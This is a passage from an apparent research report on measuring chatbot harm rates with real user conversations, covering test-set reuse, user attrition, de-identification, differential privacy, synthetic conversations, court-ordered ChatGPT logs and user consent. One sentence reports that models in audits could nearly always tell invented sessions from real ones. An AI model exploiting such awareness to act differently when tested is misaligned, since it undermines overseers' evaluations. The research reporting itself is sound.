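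Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces how much luck helps the highest-scoring version. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that choosing among 27 related versions could give as much advantage as choosing among 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the versions are. The relevant similarity is in the score used to pick the winner. In one family of models, answers to individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but chance errors in overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score weighted two tests equally, and the smaller test, with 9% of the questions, caused 91% of the chance variation. A developer who assumes that its candidates are near-copies may therefore underestimate how much luck helped the winner.

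Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena conversations helps a model on Arena-style questions. They trained three versions of a small model and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
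| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replies that a language model judged these answers, so the results don't show what would happen in live voting. The exam is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure whether the model would also have improved on conversations from other platforms. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on one platform's questions without improving on a broader test.

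### Image tests that survived years of reuse

The best counter-evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers spent about a decade tuning models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

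The researchers split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

old error − new error = (old error − true error on old kind of image) + (true error on old kind − true error on new kind) + (true error on new kind − new error).

The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test, the second any real difference in difficulty, and the third chance variation in the new sample. The new samples were too large for chance to explain the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most time to tune them to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored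 almost as well as they had on the original test.

Model similarity may help explain why so little overfitting occurred. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that when models make the same mistakes, their scores are less likely to differ by luck. The same applies to candidates run on the same prefixes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) attributes some of the protection to having many possible labels. ImageNet has 1,000, while a safety grader usually has two, harmful and harmless.

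Luck can also distort measurements of rare harms more than it distorts ImageNet scores. If a model correctly classifies about 75% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, its accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the luckiest of 20 equally accurate models would gain only about 0.4 points. In the safety example, the luckiest candidate's measured harm was 40% too low. Developers can also read the conversations on which a model failed and train it on corrected replies, which fits it to the test more directly than choosing a model by its overall score. Unlike the images in a test set, users can also stop using a product.

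Even without overfitting, a developer could rank models correctly and still give people a badly wrong forecast of how often the best one will fail. The best model on the old ImageNet test got 17.1% of those images wrong and 27.8% of the new ones, an error rate 1.6 times as high.

### When poorly served users leave

A chatbot might have 90,000 users who write in standard English and 10,000 who write in a dialect it often misunderstands. If everyone sends the same number of messages, and harm occurs at 10 per 100,000 turns for standard English speakers and 60 for dialect speakers, the overall rate is 15. If half the dialect speakers give up, the rate falls to about 12.6, and if they all leave, it falls to 10. The model hasn't become safer for anyone in either case, and once all the dialect speakers have left, the developer has no recent dialect conversations to learn from.

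Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this cycle, an example of a model changing its own data as in performative prediction. In each round, the number of users in a group is

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers.

People are more likely to keep using a model that works well for them, and the developer retrains it to minimise average error among its current users. In one simulation, two groups began at equal size, and the model was nearly equally accurate for both. Small random differences then made one group slightly smaller. That group received slightly worse service and shrank further, and after 500 rounds it supplied almost no data.

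The researchers also tested text autocomplete on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers, who used it to copy tweets, rated it and said whether they would keep using it. A training method that puts more weight on the examples a model handles worst raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and projected user retention from 70% to 85%. But the researchers assigned the tweets, so participants weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect, and the study didn't observe anyone leaving a product. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that rules that seem fair in each round can still widen the gap over time, depending on why people leave.

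No published study appears to have followed a chatbot's poorly served users from one release to the next. Meta's data does show a link between approval and staying, which is one condition for the cycle. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer.

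Groups that are rare in old conversations can also become important later. Singh and colleagues report that Russian rose from 1% of Chatbot Arena prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer who tuned a model on the April 2023 prompts would have had very little Russian to work with.

### Keeping tests independent

A developer should split the training and test data by person, rather than by conversation, to keep training material out of the test. If a random tenth of conversations goes into the test, almost everyone in the test who has ten conversations will also appear in the training data, often with similar requests. Splitting by person requires a code that links each person's conversations, which conflicts with removing account links to protect privacy. It also prevents the developer from training on the test group's conversations, including the ones that reveal new problems.

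The test conversations should also come from after the last date in the training data. This gives a more realistic test of how the model will handle future conversations, but it keeps the newest conversations out of training. Splitting by date also doesn't remove repeated requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts they examined appeared again word for word in January. Deleting the repeats would make the sample less like real use, so the developer should report results with and without them.

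Neither split protects against choosing a candidate that scored best by luck. To guard against this, the developer can seal a test set and let nobody see its conversations or scores until it has chosen a model. A sealed set becomes less useful as it ages, and it is no longer independent once the developer has used its results to change the model. A fresh sample gives the same protection with newer conversations. With 20 candidates, as in the example, the developer has already graded two million replies, so testing the winner on another 100,000 adds only 5% to the work. But if it rejects the winner and tries the next candidates on the same fresh sample, luck begins to affect the choice again.

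*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a *reusable holdout*, a test set that a developer can consult many times. The developer can see all the training data but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

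The noise makes this method costly for rare harms. Its protection depends on

2 × budget ÷ (noise × number of test items),

where a smaller value means that any one item has less influence on the answers. With 50,000 images, a budget of ten and noise of half a percentage point, the value is 0.08. For a harm that occurs 20 times per 100,000 turns, noise of half a percentage point would be 25 times the rate being measured. Reducing the noise to 5 per 100,000 while keeping the value at 0.08 would take five million turns. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies another limit, that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the test's size. That is unlikely to matter to a developer with a few dozen candidates.

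None of these methods reveals harm to a small group if the developer looks only at the total. In a sample of 100,000 turns, a language with 1% of traffic has 1,000. Even if none of those turns shows harm, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000. The developer can draw another 100,000 turns in that language, but doing so for 30 languages means grading three million. If the developer then compares each language with the average at the usual 5% significance level, one or two will probably seem different by chance.

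Some groups are harder to identify than speakers of a language, and asking users about their ethnicity or health creates a privacy risk. The training method of Hashimoto and colleagues doesn't need group labels, because it focuses on examples with large errors, whoever they come from. Attackers can exploit this, since their inputs can look like those of a poorly served minority.

Developers need separate tests to cover people who stopped using the model or never started. A developer could pay former users to say what went wrong, or ask speakers of a language it doesn't yet serve well to write and judge conversations. This is expensive and, like other purpose-written tests, can't show how common a harm will be, but it can show whether the model understands a plea for help in that language before anyone depends on the model.

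## What privacy protection removes and what it distorts

Splitting training and test data by person is one of several good testing practices that conflict with privacy. Long conversations make more realistic prefixes than short ones, but they contain more information about the user. If a developer keeps old conversations to run on later models, hackers could steal them and courts could order the developer to hand them over. Developers respond by altering the conversations or limiting who sees them, and both can change the measured rate of harm.

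### What people tell chatbots and who might read it

Personal details turn up in conversations that don't seem personal. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in public collections of chats with OpenAI's GPT models. Someone who pastes in a letter to be translated often leaves the sender's name in it. Other people described their sexual preferences or drug use without naming anyone, which software that looks only for names would miss. Those chats are now several years old, but nearly half of the respondents in the 2026 survey by Kwesi and colleagues had deleted emotionally sensitive conversations, which suggests that people still tell chatbots things they don't want kept.

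Suppose a developer stores the conversation of the tenant who wanted to frighten her landlord. An employee checking the grader's decisions might read it, and might even know her. A hacker could steal it, or an employee could send it to the wrong person by mistake. Even if the developer has removed her name, someone could still identify her from the remaining details, which is called re-identification. The conversation also exposes the landlord and his children, who may never have used the chatbot and have no setting that lets them opt out. A court could also order the developer to hand the conversation over.

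Developers have four main ways to reduce these risks. Only some of them leave a conversation that a candidate model can continue.

| Protection | What the evaluator receives | Can it supply prefixes? |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Real conversations with personal details removed or replaced | Yes |
| Automated reading | Summaries of groups of conversations, with counts | No |
| Differential privacy | Counts or rates with random noise added | Not directly |
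| Synthetic stand-ins | Invented conversations modelled on real ones | Yes, but no user wrote them |

### Removing names doesn't remove the person

After removing the link to the user's account, de-identification software searches the text for personal details. Simple rules can find phone numbers and email addresses, which have a regular format, but finding names and street addresses usually requires a language model. The software deletes each detail, replaces it with a label such as NAME, or substitutes an invented equivalent.

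Even very accurate software leaves many personal details behind in a large collection. If 10% of a million conversations contain the user's full name and the software removes 99.5% of those names, 500 conversations still contain one.

Removing every name isn't enough to protect privacy, because ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. Suppose that in a town of 50,000 people, one resident in 50 is in a dispute with a landlord, one in 100 is a nurse who works nights, and one in 50 has twins. If these facts are unrelated, we would expect about 0.2 residents to match all three. A colleague who reads the conversation and knows a night nurse with twins and a landlord dispute has probably found the right person. Identification becomes easier as someone tells a chatbot more.

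Removing more detail makes re-identification harder, but also makes the conversation less useful as a test.

### How de-identification changes the measured rate

De-identification can make a model look less honest than it is. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 when OpenAI tested it on de-identified conversations. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software was producing false positives and might be affecting the two models differently.

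OpenAI didn't explain how this could happen, but the grader looks for statements that contradict the candidate's own reasoning, which suggests one way. Suppose the tenant gave her landlord's address in her first message and the software deleted it. The candidate's reasoning mentions that the address is missing, but the candidate makes one up for the letter and doesn't tell her. The grader correctly reports a fabrication, but in the live product the model would have had the address and copied it.

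Comparing two models doesn't necessarily cancel this error. Suppose both models fabricate facts in 300 of every 100,000 replies in real use, and that 10% of prefixes lack a detail that the reply needs. If the older model invents the missing detail in 0.5% of those cases and the newer one in 2%, their measured rates will be 350 and 500 per 100,000. The newer model will look 43% worse, even though both fabricate facts equally often in real use.

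This can't have been the main error in the earlier forecast for GPT-5.4, which was far too low for fabricated facts.

De-identification can also hide harm by removing the context that makes a reply harmful. A diet plan that is acceptable for an adult may be dangerous for a 14-year-old, and the grader can't tell whether the plan is safe if the software has deleted the user's age. If a reply reveals a private person's home address and the software replaces the address with a label, the grader may mistake the reply for a harmless template.

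These errors can offset each other. If 20 of every 100,000 replies are harmful, but the software hides five of them and causes five false positives, the measured rate is still 20 per 100,000. The developer would have the right total, but a quarter of the replies counted as harmful would be false positives.

A developer could measure the distortion by running the candidate model on the original and de-identified versions of the same prefixes, inside a secure system where software grades the responses and only the two totals leave the system. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

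### When Europe treats data as anonymous

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to anonymous data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the law, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. The board took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

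Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it meets all three criteria. Each of them would be hard to meet with ordinary chat transcripts.

*No record isolation* means the data contains no combination of details unique to one person. Almost any long conversation is unique. *No linkage* means that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. If the tenant sent the letter, her landlord has a copy and could search the logs for the same sentences. *No inference* means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. A landlord who found the letter could learn from the rest of the conversation that his tenant planned to withhold rent.

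When data fails a criterion, the company has to examine whether the failure would let someone single out an individual, because failing doesn't automatically make the data personal. But if one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the company has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles that person's data separately.

Whether de-identified conversations are personal data can also depend on who holds them. A developer that keeps the originals can still identify the users, so the de-identified copies are personal data in its hands. They might be anonymous for an independent research institute with no access to the originals. However, if the developer hires the institute to grade replies on its behalf, the developer's position applies to both, so the copies are personal data for the institute too. A contract that forbids re-identification helps but isn't enough by itself.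 The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and recommends that companies reassess old data from time to time.

The draft warns companies not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it. OpenAI calls its test conversations de-identified, but outsiders can't judge whether they meet this standard without seeing them.

### Summaries instead of conversations

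Anthropic has a system, now called Anthropic Insights, that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version.

The system first has the AI model Claude read each conversation in a sample and answer fixed questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. The system then groups similar answers, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The tenant's conversation might be in a group called "Help with housing disputes". Software can then arrange thousands of these groups under a few dozen broad headings. If a question calls for a number or a choice from a fixed set of answers, the system only counts the answers.

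The system protects privacy in four layers. First, Claude is told to leave out private information when it summarises a conversation. Second, the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Third, Claude gets the same instruction when it describes a group. Fourth, a model checks the descriptions and removes any groups that still reveal something private. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups.

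Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the method costs only $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. It also revealed misuse that no single conversation would show, including a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines.

The summaries are much better at showing what people use a chatbot for than at measuring rare harm. The system correctly categorized 94% of 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. That is accurate enough to find that more than a tenth of conversations concern web and mobile app development, but it would be far too inaccurate to measure a harm that occurs 20 times in 100,000 replies, because even a tiny share of harmless replies miscategorized as harmful could outnumber the real cases.

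The minimum group size makes rare harms even harder to see. Suppose the minimum is 100 conversations. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm found in 20 of every 100,000 would appear in about 50, so the system would drop the group. Lowering the minimum would reveal the harm but could also expose the people affected.

The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report problems that aren't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something, however minor. It advises including a "nothing notable" option. Claude's descriptions can also exaggerate, partly because the system's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly.

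A candidate model can't reply to a summary, so this method can't supply prefixes for a deployment simulation. A developer could instead use it to look for new kinds of requests in recent traffic, then check whether the test sample includes them.

### Anthropic's privacy test

In 2026, before publishing summaries of Claude conversations it had produced for outside research groups, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify the users. The company first wrote a threat model listing the harms it wanted to prevent and the abilities it assumed an attacker would have.

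The threat model covers an attacker who links a named person to their use of Claude, learns a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learns something about a small group such as a local congregation, or connects an organisation to secret plans. An attacker can do harm without narrowing the possibilities to one person. Learning that one of 20 known people wants to end a relationship could be a serious breach, although learning that one of them likes swimming would matter little.

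Anthropic assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, has all the published results, can search public records and social media, and uses the most capable AI models. It gave the Imperial team the summaries, two weeks, and $1,000 in Claude credits. The team couldn't identify any user or find any breach of the threat model.

The team did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive features of the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project and the link didn't reveal who they were. It left the description in place but plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases with the team's linking method. Larger groups will protect users better but will also hide more of the rare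 harms safety researchers might want to find.

The result is good evidence that a skilled stranger would struggle to identify someone from these summaries. It is weaker evidence about people who know the user, because Anthropic limited the attacker to information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain, whereas the EDPB's draft includes partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who may have extra information. Anthropic's staff had also reviewed every description before release and redacted or removed some. The test didn't cover employees with access to the original conversations or an attack on Anthropic's servers, where those conversations remain. It also can't show how well de-identified transcripts would protect people, because transcripts contain far more detail.

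### Adding noise to a count

Even totals can reveal facts about individuals. The EDPB gives the example of a company that publishes the combined salary of its six engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that the five in one team together earn €480,000, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its summaries. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration, the last one must show high frustration.

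Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any published result can reveal about one person. Let *D* be a dataset and *D′* the same dataset without one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The smaller *ε* is, the less difference one person's data can make. When *ε* is 0.1, including someone can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. When *ε* is 1, it can make it about 2.7 times as likely.

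Suppose a developer finds 20 replies containing threats, including the one to the tenant. Someone who knows about the other 19 could infer hers from the exact total. To make the count differentially private, the developer adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. If each person contributes at most one reply, noise with a scale of 1 gives *ε* = 1. The published figure then has an 11% chance of being above 21.5 if her reply is in the data and a 4% chance if it isn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that her reply was included could become at most 73% sure either way, whatever figure the developer published.

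This protection reduces accuracy very little, because the noise it adds has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the count already varies by about 4.5 from one random sample to another.

Privacy protection requires more noise when one person can affect many results. Suppose the developer publishes counts for 20 categories of harm and a single reply could count in all of them. To keep *ε* at 1 overall with the same kind of noise, the developer would need a noise scale of 20 for each category, which gives a standard deviation of about 28. That much noise would make a count of 20 useless. The same problem arises in a single category if one user can supply 20 of the sampled replies.

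Larger samples help because the noise doesn't grow with them. In a sample of one million replies from different people, a harm that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 200 times, and noise of 28 would add an error of only 2.8 per 100,000. A harm at 2 per 100,000 would appear only about 20 times, so the noise would still be larger than the count.

Differential privacy works well for publishing the rates of common harms, but the noisy counts it produces can't serve as prefixes. Differential privacy is also hard to apply to written summaries, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, so Anthropic uses several layers of protection and tests them instead of relying on a mathematical guarantee.

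### Synthetic stand-ins for real conversations

A developer can also have a model write new conversations that resemble the real ones. The tenant's messages might become those of a shop owner who wants to scare a supplier into paying. The candidate model can reply to the invented conversation as it would to a real one, and the developer can share that conversation without revealing the tenant's own words.

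A stand-in isn't automatically anonymous. If the shop owner also mentions a broken boiler and the school that the supplier's children attend, the landlord might recognise the original. The EDPB warns that people can sometimes use synthetic data to learn new facts about a particular person. One way to check is to produce the synthetic data twice, with and without that person's records, and see whether an inference about them works only when their records are included.

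Training the writing model with differential privacy gives a firmer privacy guarantee, but makes it harder to reproduce rare requests, including dangerous ones that a safety evaluator would want to find. With *ε* = 0.1, the data of any three people can change the chance of a given result by a factor of at most *e*^0.3, or about 1.35. If only three users have discovered a dangerous way to phrase a request, the synthetic conversations can be at most 35% more likely to include it than if those users' data had been left out.

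Invented conversations also bring back the problem of evaluation awareness. In the audits that Ahlqvist and colleagues studied, models could nearly always tell an invented session from a real one. Markov and colleagues found that synthetic examples were much less useful than real traffic for training a classifier, though their study used older models.

A developer could check how well synthetic prefixes substitute for real ones by running the same candidate model on both. If the real prefixes produce harm at a rate of 20 per 100,000 and the synthetic ones at 12, outsiders who use the synthetic set would know that it gives rates 40% too low for that model. But they would have to trust the developer's comparison, and the gap might be different for the next model.

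A developer can also replace only the most sensitive part of a conversation. OpenAI already simulates some tools' responses in its tests of coding agents, and a developer could use the same approach to replace a private file with an invented one. Keeping the user's words should make the test more realistic, though those words may still identify the user.

### ChatGPT logs in court

None of these methods protects the original conversations if a developer keeps them and a court demands them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI models, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

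On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The news organisations asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) asked to hand over only the relevant logs and said that releasing logs before it finished de-identifying them would greatly increase the privacy risk. It also argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

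Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million and later refused to reconsider. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that users have a weaker privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily shared with OpenAI than people have in secretly recorded phone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the three safeguards he considered adequate: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order limiting who could see them. The logs therefore went to the other side in the lawsuit but didn't become public.

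The case also shows how de-identification can ruin data for its intended purpose. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI's first version of the sample contained over 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, but the news organisations say it still hid many of their names and web domains, which they needed to search for their own articles.

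The news organisations also say that missing conversations skewed the sample. According to their filing, OpenAI had deleted over a million of the selected conversations and replaced them with others, and it replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. They put the total at 10%, although these figures come to nearer 9%. They argue that the replacements made the sample less likely to include conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. The same kind of selection bias arises in a safety test when users delete their most sensitive chats.

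In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The News Plaintiffs say these are two collections that OpenAI had already de-identified and that it used in internal evaluations of whether its models reproduced copyrighted text. If they are right, the order covers conversations that a developer had set aside for testing its own models.

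In the July filing, the news organisations accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence and misleading the court about its ability to search the logs. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it said the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The request for sanctions still appears to be undecided. By 2 November 2026, the news organisations were also waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

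A developer can reduce this risk by deleting conversations soon after grading them and keeping only the totals. But if the rate of harm later rises, the developer can't run the new model on the old prefixes to find out whether the model or its users changed. A lawsuit may also require the developer to keep conversations it had promised to delete.

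## Whether users have agreed to become test material

Keeping a conversation private doesn't settle whether the developer may use it. Even if software removed every identifying detail from the tenant's request for a frightening letter, she would still not have agreed to help test the next model. Conversely, someone who donates their chats to a public dataset has agreed to the use, but a relative may still recognise them from the chats.

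### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat personal accounts very differently from business accounts. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on people's ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless they opt out, and opting out covers only new conversations.

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it announced that it was "giving users the choice" of whether to allow training. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they couldn't use Claude without choosing. Anthropic would keep the conversations of people who allowed training for five years instead of 30 days. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the same change as a move from opt-in to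 opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because everyone had to answer, but The Verge reported that the pop-up had a large "Accept" button above a smaller training switch preset to "On".

Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 and kept the opt-out. A comparison of the two versions by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that Anthropic added research on AI's effects on society to its stated uses of personal data.

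Google's main control is a setting called Keep Activity. While it is on, Google may use chats to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them to judge whether replies were inaccurate or harmful, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The table compares the terms for personal accounts, with some details from OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

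| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to refuse training | Switch off model improvement | Switch off model improvement | Switch off Keep Activity |
| What the company may still use | Conversations the user rates | Conversations the user rates, and any flagged for safety review | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats, and anonymised data |
| How long chats last if training is allowed | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Up to five years, de-identified | 18 months by default |
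| What deletion doesn't reach | Copies already de-identified and unlinked from the account | Training already under way or finished | Chats a reviewer has read, kept for up to three years |

Business customers get more protection than consumers and have more bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data without permission. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies from its strongest models for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had nothing stored, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and then backed down. Eligible customers can now use the models with nothing retained until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the monitoring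 data in the customer's own cloud. Consumers had no comparable negotiation over the five-year rule.

### Does "improving models" include testing them?

OpenAI tells consumers that training on their content improves its models' "general capabilities and safety", but doesn't mention tests. However, on its page about sharing API data, it tells business customers who volunteer their data that the data will "inform future evaluation and training of models".

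A consumer could reasonably take "improve" to include testing, since a developer can't make a model safer without measuring how it behaves. Training is also more intrusive in one respect, because a model can memorise a passage and repeat it to strangers, while a test prefix stays inside the company. Most people who knowingly accept training would probably accept testing too.

The wording matters more for people who have refused training. Williams and colleagues left them out of OpenAI's deployment simulations, so refusing training also kept their chats out of testing in that study. Anthropic's terms list improving its services and conducting research, "excluding model training", as a separate purpose from the training that users can refuse. On one reading, Anthropic could test a new model on the chats of someone who has opted out. When it produced summaries for outside researchers in 2026,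 it took Claude Code sessions only from people who had opted in to model improvement. Anthropic states no such limit for the roughly 500,000 Claude.ai conversations it also used.

Anthropic explicitly says it may use flagged conversations to "advance AI safety research" even after a user opts out. These are also the conversations a developer would most want for a test set of hard cases. Google's settings don't stop the company from anonymising chats and using the data to improve its services, which could include testing.

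### The case for not asking

A developer can argue that it doesn't need specific consent to use conversations because testing protects users, including those whose conversations are in the test, and the risk to each of them is small. If a chatbot handles 60 billion messages a month and the developer samples 200,000, someone who sends 300 messages that month has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having any of them sampled. Software does most of the reading, and the company publishes only totals. The developer can also argue that asking everyone first would bias the results by leaving out people who don't answer.

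The risk of a biased sample is a good argument for letting a company run the tests, but it doesn't excuse hiding them. The bias comes mainly from requiring people to opt in, so a company can keep most conversations in the sample while stating prominently that it tests new models on old chats and letting users opt out. If a clear notice would make a large share of users refuse, that would be evidence that they hadn't accepted the practice before.

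Publishing only totals addresses concerns about exposure, but some people object to their data being used at all. A translator may not want to help a company build a product that competes with her, even if the company hides her name. Her objection is weaker than that of someone whose secrets might leak, but the company can respect it with very little effort.

The risk calculation also leaves out people who never used the chatbot. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for having the necessary rights and permissions for whatever they submit, but a tenant won't ask her landlord's permission before complaining about him. Nobody could run a chatbot if every person mentioned in a chat had to agree, so consent can't justify using the landlord's details. Because he hasn't consented, the developer needs another justification, such as a strong public benefit, and has a greater duty to remove those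 details.

Children and people in crisis are hard to fit into any consent scheme. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and on linked accounts the parent may control whether conversations can be used to improve its models. That includes conversations about something a 15-year-old is hiding from that parent. But if the developer excluded teenagers, it couldn't measure how often its model harms them. Medicine has had the same problem, because drug companies long left children out of trials and doctors had to guess at their doses.

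The company also benefits, because a good test result lets it release a product sooner and gives it something to show regulators. That doesn't make the test wrong, any more than profit makes it wrong to test a drug. But the need to protect users doesn't justify every test that benefits the company. For example, it wouldn't justify running the same prefixes to find out which model keeps people chatting longest.

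### A suicidal user's conversation

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge such cases without relying on what people clicked. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but would be outraged if the doctor passed them to an employer. To compare two flows, Nissenbaum looks at who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

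A man might tell a chatbot that he plans to kill himself and has told nobody else. Months later, the developer might replay the de-identified conversation to check whether a candidate model would steer him towards help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 200,000 messages would include about 100 such messages.

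The test has the same sender, subject and kind of information as the original chat, but the recipients and the terms of sharing are different. The man wrote to get a reply, and his message now goes to another model and a grader so that the company can decide whether to release a product.

People disagree about what norms apply because confiding in chatbots is so new. If a chatbot is like a diary, any other reader is an intruder, but if it is like a crisis line, reviewing old conversations to improve later responses is ordinary practice. Even for a crisis line, the purpose matters. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity's terms disclosed this, but after Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, there was an outcry and the charity ended it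 within days. Anonymity and disclosure had not been enough, because people had written in for help with a crisis and their messages were being used to improve a commercial product.

Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting as well as or better than the old one. Checking that the next model responds well to suicidal people serves the man's purpose in writing, but tuning a model to hold his attention doesn't. Having contractors read his words is harder to defend than having software grade the reply, though some people have to read such cases to check the software's grading.

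Two current practices count against the developer even when its purpose is good. If the man recovers and deletes the chat, OpenAI may keep a copy already de-identified and unlinked from his account. A developer might use that copy once in a random sample, but in a set of hard cases it could use the copy to test every new model for years. De-identification also means that a reviewer who reads his message has no way to get help to him. In a medical study that asks about suicide, researchers normally plan how they will respond to someone at risk.

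### Legal grounds in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and de-identifying a conversation is itself a use. Consent is one possible basis, but a setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent, so companies mostly rely on their legitimate interests instead. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites the company's interests and those of "broader society" as the basis for improving its services and conducting research.

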